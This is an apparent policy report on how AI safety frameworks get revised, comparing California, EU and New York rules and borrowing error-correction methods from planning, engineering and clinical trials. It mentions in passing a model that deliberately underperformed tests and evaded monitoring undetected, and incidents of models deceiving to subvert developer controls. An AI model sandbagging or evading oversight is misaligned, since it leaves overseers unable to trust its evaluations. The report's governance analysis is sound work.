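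Suppose a company gave a 90 per cent chance that none of its models would reach the top tier for hacking before 2028, and one did so in 2026. At least one of its assumptions was probably wrong, and the company could look for the error in the assumptions it had written down. But a missed forecast is not among the Code's examples of grounds for an early assessment. A developer would have a grade 4 clause if it specified how large a miss would lead it to change a particular test, and in which direction.

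Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, their full framework and any update within five business days. They publish only summaries, and only "as necessary", so the public may not see the explanation in a changelog. The five-day rule covers updates but not assessments. If a developer reassessed its framework after an incident and changed nothing, the rule wouldn't require it to tell the AI Office why.

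Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

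The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's rules on revision almost word for word, including the yearly review, the 30 days, the undefined "material modification" and the phrase about "any criteria". However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas a Californian framework describes how the developer approaches it. This difference could matter, because a company that wrote only that it would update its framework as its understanding improved would find that harder to defend in New York.

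New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours but doesn't connect these reports to the framework. A developer could report an incident on time and then wait most of a year before reviewing the threshold that had failed. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses that would prompt an assessment in Europe would not qualify.

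New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, so developers have the same incentive as in California to keep their frameworks vague.

The state is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to implement the Act. The office can make rules, and may consider requiring developers to publish more information after an incident or to send the office their frameworks. Its rules could therefore settle some questions the legislature left open, such as how much detail a description of update criteria needs. From 2028, the office must report each year on incidents and recommend any changes to the Act.

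The table compares the three sets of rules. The grade is the one a developer would earn by doing the minimum.

| | California | EU Code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026; 2027 for older models | 1 January 2027 |
| Scheduled review | Yearly | Every 12 months | Yearly |
| Events that force an earlier review | None | Three examples | None |
| Reasons for changes | Justification of material changes | Changelog for every update | Justification of material changes |
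| Who receives the reasons | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days | The public, within 30 days |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | European Commission | Attorney General; new state office |
| Powers | Up to $1 million per violation | Information requests, access to models, recalls | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Grade | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A legal minimum can also lower standards, as when Microsoft cited regulatory obligations for making its own reviews rarer.

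### The compliance documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to meet these laws. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code.

The new document lists some grounds for revision that are not in the Preparedness Framework, such as incidents elsewhere in the industry and changes in the law. At each yearly assessment, OpenAI also reconsiders the factors it uses to decide whether an update is needed, which is a sensible precaution in case it chose the wrong ones. But the new document has no equivalent of OpenAI's promise in the Preparedness Framework about failing safeguards, or of that framework's five criteria for scope. Overall, the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, is more precise about evidence.

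The governance framework is also vaguer than the Code it summarises. The Code's grounds for early assessment score 3, but OpenAI's public version scores 2 because it reduces them to a list of factors for its lawyers to consider. OpenAI's commitment to the Code goes further than its public summary suggests.

The two documents differ more in scope. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the governance framework includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risk categories. OpenAI describes its approach to that category as exploratory and has not yet defined detailed tiers for it. The governance framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's argument that persuasion falls short of severe harm is weaker at that lower threshold, since a manipulation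 campaign could more plausibly lead to 50 deaths than to thousands.

OpenAI also warns that its tiers for loss of control, except those on self-improvement, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". It does not specify in this warning what evidence would lead it to revise them.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets out tiers of capability and protections. Anthropic didn't discuss in the announcement how it will revise the framework. Under SB 53, the company must review the framework every year, but it doesn't promise to do the same for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

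Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy" and says the policy may exceed or otherwise differ from the legal requirements. If the policy is therefore separate from Anthropic's compliance framework, California's rules on revision apply only to the compliance framework, and Anthropic didn't legally have to justify any of the changes it made to the voluntary policy in 2026.

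Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Within three months, in February, it rewrote its voluntary policy. If the division holds, Anthropic's long public explanation of the rewrite was its own choice, and another company could make a similar change without explaining it.

A regulator could challenge the division. New York defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and both companies' voluntary policies appear to fit that description. The developers would answer that the law requires them to publish *a* framework, and they have done so. The text supports them, though the ban on misleading statements about risk still applies to both documents.

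### When the two documents differ

A developer has to follow the compliance framework where it is stricter than the voluntary policy, but can probably drop any extra commitments in the voluntary policy without having to explain why. Readers could easily mistake the voluntary policies' promises for legal obligations, because those policies are older and much better known.

Keeping two documents lets a company be more ambitious in the one that carries no penalties, and experiment there with commitments it isn't sure it can keep. OpenAI's higher grade for its voluntary framework is consistent with this, though one company is weak evidence. The drawback is that the promises most worth enforcing may end up in the voluntary document, where nobody can enforce them.

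METR (2025) drafted an example framework from the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53, with sections on what triggers an assessment, what an assessment contains and how to record changes. A developer could in principle add its voluntary commitments to such a framework, keeping everything in a single document, and mark which commitments the law requires.

The law may still affect the voluntary Preparedness Framework where it overlaps with the governance framework. The governance framework's top tier for hacking is defined almost the same way as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has said it will rewrite. OpenAI has also committed to keeping the governance framework up to date with its policies. If it changes the Critical level, it should therefore change the governance framework's tier too, and publish its justification within 30 days. If it changes only the Preparedness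 Framework, it will have two definitions of the same danger and will be legally bound by the old one.

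## How other fields state what would change a plan

The laws on frontier AI leave developers to decide what would count as evidence against their own frameworks. Philosophers of science, military planners, water managers, safety engineers and medical statisticians have worked on how to make that decision in advance. The stopping rules of clinical trials are the most exact of their methods, but they need plenty of data on a fixed question. Developers rarely have such data about catastrophic risk, so the looser methods are easier for them to borrow.

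### Claims that exclude an observation

In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must exclude some possible observation. The claim that all swans are white excludes black swans, so a single black swan would disprove it, although no number of white swans could prove it. If a claim is compatible with anything that might happen, no observation can show that it is false.

A test's pass mark is a decision, so it can't be true or false, but the developer chooses it based on a belief that can be. For example, the developer may believe that models scoring below the mark give novices no real help in making a weapon. A laboratory study in which novices do much better with such a model than without it would contradict that belief, whereas no result would contradict a promise to update a framework as understanding improves.

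Beliefs about rare catastrophes rule out very few observations. Suppose a developer believes that its safeguards keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand per year. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against this, but it would come too late, and a year without one is almost no evidence in favour. Even if the models never changed, establishing the claim with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The developer therefore has to test supporting claims about events that happen often enough to count, such as how many jailbreaks get past a filter.

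The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that nobody can test a claim entirely on its own, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them again supposed an unseen planet, but there wasn't one, and the error was in Newton's theory.

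A developer would face the same problem if someone made a pathogen with the help of a model that had scored below the risk threshold. The threshold may have been too high, the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or the person may have been more skilled than the novices the developer had in mind. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the developer will be tempted to choose the cheapest remedy.

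Listing the assumptions beforehand gives investigators specific things to check and makes it harder to invent a convenient excuse, though it doesn't settle which assumption failed. The astronomers' defense of Newton's theory was respectable because they said where to point telescopes to check it. A developer that blames its test should likewise be able to say what a better test would find.

### Assumption-based planning

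RAND developed a method for finding such assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps for checking an existing plan. Dewar's later book of the same name illustrates the steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio.

| Step | What the planners do | The dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find load-bearing assumptions | List what the plan takes for granted, and pick out what its success most depends on | The guest is free on Friday; the evening is dry |
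| 2. Find vulnerable assumptions | Ask what could plausibly break each one within the planning period | On a first date, the guest may well decline |
| 3. Set signposts | Choose events or thresholds that would show an assumption weakening | That morning's forecast is for rain |
| 4. Take shaping actions | Try to make the assumption turn out as they want | Reserve a table; have an unreliable car repaired |
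| 5. Take hedging actions | Prepare for the assumption to fail anyway | Arrange to borrow a neighbour's car |

The early steps are harder than they look, because people stop noticing what they take for granted. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. He was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished.

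To find vulnerable assumptions for the Army, the RAND team had to stop experts from simply extending current trends. It asked 16 of them to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep and having to guess the Army's role in the new world. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about that world, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman. The team used their questions to identify which changes they thought both possible and important, then matched those changes to the assumptions they would break.

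A good signpost must be unambiguous, and Dewar and colleagues admit that this is difficult. The Army assumed, for example, that it would remain central to keeping the peace around the world. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would count against the assumption but wouldn't be decisive. Even stepping into three of the next four conflicts wouldn't be. Planners still have to judge how many such cases are enough, but if they write the signpost down, they at least have to think about the number in advance.

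The RAND team also provides a test for when to act. Planners can wait if they expect enough warning to respond in time, or if a response would work quickly even after the assumption had failed. Otherwise they should act now. AI developers may not meet either condition. Anthropic has admitted that it recognised a significant acceleration in its research only after it had happened, and strong security for model weights takes a long time to build. Where both problems apply, developers need to prepare early even if they have a signpost.

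Signposts must also be genuine. Dewar and colleagues were thinking of enemies who send false messages, but a model that deliberately does badly on a test would mislead its developer in the same way. OpenAI found that Astra could do badly on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who invented it. Dewar reports that it typically uncovers at least one or two hidden assumptions that matter, which is useful but doesn't show that the resulting plans do better. Dewar and colleagues had earlier conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove that they do, and that following one plan over time couldn't either unless a competing plan ran in parallel.

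### Trigger values and prepared responses

In 2001, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed adaptive policymaking, which builds on RAND's method. As Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe it, policymakers define what success would mean, draw up a basic plan and strengthen it against foreseeable problems. They then choose signposts and give each one a trigger, a critical value at which they will take further action. Finally, they prepare the action in advance. It can take four forms:

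- A defensive action protects the plan's benefits without changing the plan.
- A corrective action adjusts the plan.
- A capitalising action takes advantage of an opportunity to improve it.
- A reassessment reopens the whole plan because the assumptions critical to its success have clearly failed.

Most safety frameworks include many triggers for defensive action, such as a test score that brings stronger safeguards into force, but none for reassessment.

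Haasnoot and colleagues combined this approach with a method for estimating when each policy will stop being good enough, which they call its sell-by date. They tried it on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Their targets for the next hundred years were no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage no more than about once every ten years. Using expert judgement and earlier modelling, they estimated that current policy would meet these targets for about 30 years and that small improvements would add another ten.

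The planners could then choose among sequences of policies. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres would need no new infrastructure and would be enough until the 2050s. Raising it by 1.1 metres would be enough beyond 2100, but would be expensive and damage wildlife habitats. Haasnoot and colleagues concluded that the government didn't need to raise the lake that far before 2080, but should restrict building around it now so that the larger rise remained possible.

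New modelling soon moved one of the dates, suggesting that current policy might last about 50 years, not 30. The method can tolerate such an error because nobody has to take the expensive step until monitoring shows it is necessary. Fixing the construction date in advance would have meant spending the money two decades early.

Even in this favourable case, the researchers were more exact about what to watch than about when to act. They suggested monitoring how much land farmers use and which crops they grow, since both affect demand for water and change slowly, but didn't set a trigger value for either. They also found that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy is failing. It is even harder to tell when an AI developer promises only to avoid unacceptable risk.

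Extreme events are also hard to use as evidence. The highest river flows in the Netherlands vary so much from year to year that water managers can't tell from a short record whether climate change is making floods worse. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore prefer gradual signs such as sea level. Catastrophes caused by AI would be rarer than floods, and gradual signs are less reliable for AI because a new model can change them suddenly. The Dutch also have decades to respond, whereas OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing that it might have reached the Critical level.

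### Defeaters and safety performance indicators

Engineers who build self-driving cars also have to justify a system before they have seen everything that can go wrong with it. Many of them write a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces this definition to a British defence standard. The argument is a tree, with a general claim at the top, more specific claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

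A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. Suppose engineers claim that a car can detect pedestrians at night. A night trial in which it misses several pedestrians rebuts the claim. If the engineers discover that they ran all their trials on dry roads, that undercuts the claim, because nobody has checked whether the car can detect pedestrians in the rain. The distinction would be useful to AI developers because much of the evidence against their thresholds undercuts a test without establishing that the models are dangerous.

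Engineers can look for defeaters before the product is in use, but they won't find them all. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that anticipating every failure becomes harder as systems grow more complex and autonomous. UL 4600 therefore also requires safety performance indicators to check the safety argument against what happens on the road.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how these indicators work. An engineer attaches a measurement and a limit to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement breaches the limit, the claim is false, and the company must find out why and respond. It may revise the argument, change the software, reduce the cars' speed or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet. A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within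 the limit.

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as crashes. A leading indicator picks up earlier signs of trouble, such as a backup system that keeps switching on unexpectedly. UL 4600 doesn't allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm later recorded, and recalibrating those indicators accordingly. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule for correcting its automated tests after a laboratory study contradicts them.

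Ratiu and colleagues go further and propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One would raise an alarm whenever a crash or other loss occurred even though no lower-level indicator had breached its limit. Such an event means the company was measuring the wrong things or had set its limits badly, so it is revising evidence in the sense used here. The alarm is easy to define because it requires only records of losses and breaches.

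UL 4600 doesn't guarantee that the limits are sensible. Its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories, says that it sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The company writing the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means, and could choose limits that it will never breach. Ratiu and colleagues add that researchers have not thoroughly studied the limitations of these indicators or the difficulty of using them on a large scale.

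Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted the approach to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed a partly automated system that connects claims about a model to safety performance indicators, so that new evidence prompts developers to revise the argument. They demonstrated it on a safety case template for a model's hacking abilities.

Confidence in a conclusion also falls as the number of uncertain steps it depends on grows. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model cannot help hackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each component, confidence in the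 conclusion would fall to about 70 per cent.

This calculation treats the components as independent, and a developer could do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments. But Barrett and colleagues considered only a fragment, and 95 per cent is a low standard when the risk is a catastrophe. They doubt that developers can reach the necessary confidence when the argument depends on predicting the future. They still found the exercise worthwhile, because estimating the numbers can improve the argument. They recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters as well, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

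The largest obstacle to using indicators for AI is the shortage of harmless failures. A fleet of cars produces many near misses for every fatal crash, so engineers can learn a lot before anyone dies. AI developers have similar data on jailbreaks, which people attempt constantly, but far less on sabotage by their own models. A limit based on an old model's behaviour may also mean little for a new model that is better at hiding what it does.

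### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers often look at a trial's results before it ends, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients the old treatment if the new one is clearly better. But each extra look increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. If researchers test a useless treatment once, using the usual standard, they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it makes a difference. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result meets that standard, the chance rises to about 14 per cent.

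In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule that keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent. The table gives their boundaries for five equally spaced looks at the data. The third column gives each boundary as a difference between the two groups in standard errors, the typical size of the variation due to chance. The last column gives the probability that a useless treatment would produce a difference at least that large at that look.

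| Look | Share of data collected | Difference needed to stop | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), so in effect the new treatment needs the same total lead at every look. If it would need 40 more recoveries than the old treatment at the end of the trial, it also needs 40 more at the first look, when researchers have data on only a fifth of the patients. The benefit per patient must therefore be five times as large at the first look. Early results need to be this strong because small groups of patients can easily differ by luck, and because stopping early means giving up the data that would have exposed the mistake.

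If the trial runs to the end, the rule makes a benefit only slightly harder to establish, because the final boundary is 2.04 instead of the 1.96 that researchers would use with a single look. Stuart Pocock had earlier proposed using the same boundary, about 2.41, at all five looks, which makes it easier to stop early but noticeably harder to establish a benefit at the end.

This is the only one of the four methods that mathematically guarantees a limit on false alarms, provided the researchers follow the plan. The guarantee doesn't make the estimates accurate. A trial that stops early tends to overestimate the benefit, because it is most likely to cross the boundary when luck has favoured the treatment. The method also still requires judgement. An independent committee usually reviews the interim results without showing them to the sponsor, and it can recommend continuing after a boundary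 has been crossed, for example because of concerns about side effects. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, an asymmetry that a safety framework could copy.

AI developers also review their thresholds repeatedly. Suppose a company asks every quarter whether one of its thresholds is too cautious, and has a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly answering yes. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer over three years is about 46 per cent. A company that loosens a threshold after the first yes, and never tightens it after a no, will drift towards weaker rules even if it conducts every review honestly.

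However, developers can't simply adopt the O'Brien–Fleming numbers. The rule is meant for trials in which each look adds data about the same treatment, whereas developers keep changing their models, and most of their evidence doesn't come from randomised comparisons. The rule does suit laboratory studies that randomly assign novices to work with or without a model. Planned early looks could shorten such studies when a model's effect is very large. They probably wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's long biology trial, where the results were ambiguous even at the end.

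### Whether planned revision happens

All these methods rely on people following their plans when the evidence arrives. The best evidence on whether they do comes from American regulators. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programmes in which regulators had both promised to re-examine an existing rule and systematically tried to gather new evidence for the review. Of the 32 initiatives they collected, mostly in environment, health and safety, five met both conditions.

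McCray and colleagues dropped more than half of the 32 because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out the plan, or because it hadn't involved substantive changes to rules. These included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they couldn't confirm that an agency had kept any of them. In other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence about their effects, or gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

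| Programme that qualified | Who assesses the evidence | Who acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality standards | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) researchers, checked by outside scientists | The EPA's policy officials | Every five years by law, often late |
| Aviation safety | National Transportation Safety Board | Federal Aviation Administration | After every civil aviation accident |
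| Drug safety | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA | As reports of side effects arrive |
| Human nutrition | Panels of the National Academies | Government agencies | Formerly about every five years, now when sponsors pay |
| Animal nutrition | National Academies | State governments | When sponsors pay |

The air-quality programme is the most developed. Between 1980 and the time of the survey, the EPA revised its standard for airborne particles three times. It began by limiting all suspended particles, then concentrated on those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5, as studies found that smaller particles did more harm. These revisions changed what the agency measured as well as how much it permitted. Across all the pollutants, some reviews tightened a standard and others relaxed one, as one would expect if evidence drove the changes. By contrast,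 none of Anthropic's seven evidence-based changes made its policy stricter.

McCray and colleagues found that the successful programmes had been imposed from outside. Congress required the EPA's air-quality reviews. It also made the Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on DC-10 airliners and critics had accused the aviation regulator of resisting the Board's advice. Agencies were understandably reluctant because they had little money for re-examining old rules, feared looking inconsistent, and found it harder to enforce a rule that might soon change.

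The programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided what to do about it, but kept the two connected. The Transportation Safety Board excludes aviation regulators from its deliberations on the cause of a crash, but it sends its recommendations to the responsible authorities, which have carried out more than 80 per cent of them. A scheduled review gave people a reason to pay for research, because the findings could change the rule. Congress increased funding for studies of airborne particles, and the EPA aimed this work at the coming reviews.

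In McCray and colleagues' account, none of the five programmes named in advance the finding that would change a rule. On the revision grade, the air-quality law would score 2 for its fixed schedule, and the investigation of every aviation accident would score 3. These examples are a reason not to treat a grade of 4 as essential. Outside scientists and investigators protect against a biased reading of the evidence, which is also the main reason to name the evidence beforehand. A company that assesses its own thresholds and decides whether to change them lacks this protection, so it has more need of a precise clause.

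McCray and colleagues call their survey preliminary and found many of their cases by asking around, so five in 32 is not an estimate of how often regulators in general correct themselves. They also didn't compare the results of adaptive and ordinary programmes. They showed that planned revision can happen and identified features the successful programmes shared, but some of these may not have caused the success. A five-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI, where a threshold can become outdated between two releases.

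The findings are still a warning about relying on promised reviews. The EPA ran late despite a legal deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents had sued and won court orders. In California, the Attorney General enforces the yearly review of AI frameworks, so outsiders who think a review is overdue or was only a formality depend on that office to act.

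## What an error-correcting framework would contain

A developer could combine these methods in a public register of the load-bearing assumptions behind its framework. Each entry would name a signpost, its data source, the resulting change to the framework, the decision-maker and the deadline. The developer would also need rules on how strong the evidence must be and when evidence may not be used to loosen a threshold. Outsiders would check the developer's work, and the developer would keep a record of its past errors.

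### A register of assumptions

An assumption belongs in the register if the framework's requirements would have to change were the assumption false. That test should keep the list short. The entries in this table are invented, but developers have relied on all four assumptions.

| Assumption | Signpost | Data source | Change | Who decides, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments keep models off the internet | One connection to an outside machine | Network logs | Safeguards for large internal deployments also cover tests | Head of security, 7 days |
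| Scarce specialists are the main barrier to novel weapons | Teams of ordinary scientists with the model complete a harmless stand-in task twice as often as teams without it | Randomised laboratory study | The threshold also covers help to whole teams | Board, 60 days |
| Rivals would carry on if one developer paused | Two of three named rivals also pause within six months | Public announcements | The developer restores a fixed limit on its own risk | Board, 90 days |
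| A model that passes the replication tasks is nearly dangerous | Two successive models pass, then fail every task in a harder set | Tests run by outsiders | A higher pass mark | Board, with an outside reviewer's agreement, 90 days |

Every entry would tighten the framework except the last, which would loosen it. The deadlines are there because a provisional change within a week is better than a polished one the following year, and a company busy with an emergency will tend to put off rewriting its rules, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident.

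Developers and evaluators have already written parts of such a register. Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of a model includes a section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment." The heading is right, but the section covers a risk rating rather than the policy's thresholds.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders, has developers publish two useful numbers. One is an early-warning score, below which they are confident that a model is not dangerous. The other is their best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. Suppose these are 40 and 70. If a model scores 35 and a laboratory study finds that it helps novices a great deal, the early-warning score is too high. If a model scores 80 and helps nobody, the upper estimate is wrong or the test is a poor proxy for danger. METR wants developers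 to justify changes to these numbers publicly, but it doesn't ask them to state beforehand which results would lead to a change.

The broadest assumptions need entries most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Almost everything Anthropic does depends on that belief. A promise to stop is worth much more if outsiders know what would change the belief.

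### Standards for loosening and tightening

A developer that wrongly loosens a threshold may contribute to a catastrophe, whereas one that wrongly keeps it strict loses money and delays useful products. Suppose the first mistake is 20 times as bad as the second. Loosening the threshold is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is too strict exceeds 20/21, or about 95 per cent, while tightening it is worthwhile once the chance that it is too lax exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the true ratio, but if a developer published its estimate, outsiders could check its decisions against that figure.

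A safety officer could tighten a threshold alone and at once, on reasonable suspicion. The change would lapse after 90 days unless the board confirmed it, so a false alarm would do little harm. To loosen a threshold, the developer would have to present two independent kinds of evidence, get an outside reviewer's written agreement, and give 30 days' public notice. In METR's template, a committee approves each update at least two weeks before the developer adopts it, but the public sees it only when it takes effect.

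The higher standard also slows the gradual weakening of rules that repeated reviews can cause. If it cut the chance of wrongly loosening the rules at each quarterly review from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such error in three years would fall from 46 per cent to 11 per cent.

The developer also needs a rule for changing thresholds that its models may be about to cross. A model counts as near a threshold if the developer's range of estimates includes the threshold, or if an outside evaluator finds it plausible that the model has already crossed it. While any model is near a threshold, the developer may correct the threshold's wording, but it must publish its judgement under both the old and new wording. If the two judgements differ, it must keep the old safeguards for current models. Under this rule, Anthropic could have corrected its automated-research threshold in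 July 2026 and still told readers whether its models met the April version.

A weakness of this rule is that a developer may not know how close its model is to a threshold. If later evidence shows that the model was close when the wording changed, the developer should then publish the missing judgement.

### Reviewers and a record of failed expectations

Anthropic already sets sensible conditions for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers can't have close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But it must obtain a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report both covers a model over the automated-research threshold and redacts information a reader would need to judge the risk. The threshold Anthropic loosened in July therefore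 also helps determine when outside review is compulsory.

Reviewers also need to see the work early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI has since named four organisations that will work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). One of them, Transluce, has a task close to what a register needs. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, so they could find that a test is bad even if every model passes it.

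Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the pilots fall short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who agreed.

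A register would give these reviewers the more definite job of checking whether a named signpost has occurred. That question is much narrower than whether a company is safe, which a reviewer with partial access can always answer with hedges. If a reviewer clearly stated that a signpost had occurred, the company would find that hard to explain away.

The developer should also keep a list of its past expectations and how they turned out. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a partial example, because it preserves the original wording of former goals, with their target dates and the company's stated confidence. But a company can meet all its goals while its beliefs about risk are wrong, so the list should also include forecasts, such as OpenAI's expectation that it would update its framework before any model reached the Critical level.

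If the developer attaches probabilities to its expectations, readers can use the list to test its judgement. Suppose it was 90 per cent confident in each of ten expectations and five failed. If the expectations were independent and its confidence was justified, that many failures would happen about once in 600 times. Real expectations often fail together for a single reason, so the result would be weaker evidence of poor judgement than this figure suggests, but still a good reason to trust the developer's next forecast less.

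### A worked entry

Suppose a framework relies on a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, and the developer assumes the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Outside testers send it 3,000 such requests, chosen independently of one another, and count the misses.

| Misses in 3,000 | What the result means | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supports the assumption | Keeps relying on the filter, and repeats the test in six months or when the filter or model changes |
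| 1 to 6 | Settles nothing | Adds a temporary second check within 7 days, and has testers run 7,000 more tests within 30 |
| 7 or more | Contradicts the assumption | Within 14 days, amends the framework so that this filter alone is no longer a sufficient safeguard |

If the filter missed exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no misses would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Finding no misses therefore puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate at about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the expected number of misses is three. Chance would produce six or more about 8 per cent of the time and seven or more about 3 per cent, so seven is the smallest number that contradicts the assumption at the 5 per cent level.

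The next table gives the probability of each result for filters of different quality.

| True miss rate | No misses | One to six | Seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 26% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 60% | 39% |
| 1 in 300 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

Even a filter twice as good as the developer assumed would usually produce an inconclusive result. A developer that planned only for clear results would therefore often choose its response after seeing the result, which the register is meant to prevent.

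Running another 3,000 tests after two or three misses is tempting, but it can make a filter seem proven when it is not. If the filter's true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the developer repeats the whole test until one batch is decisive, that batch will be clean about 60 per cent of the time.

The entry should therefore allow one extension and count all 10,000 tests together. Three or fewer misses would support the assumption, and 18 or more would contradict it. Over both stages, a filter with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 6 per cent of the time and fail about 4 per cent. The pass rate is slightly above 5 per cent because the filter gets a second chance. The extra tests mostly help good filters. A filter that misses 1 in 5,000 would pass 89 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent with the first batch alone.

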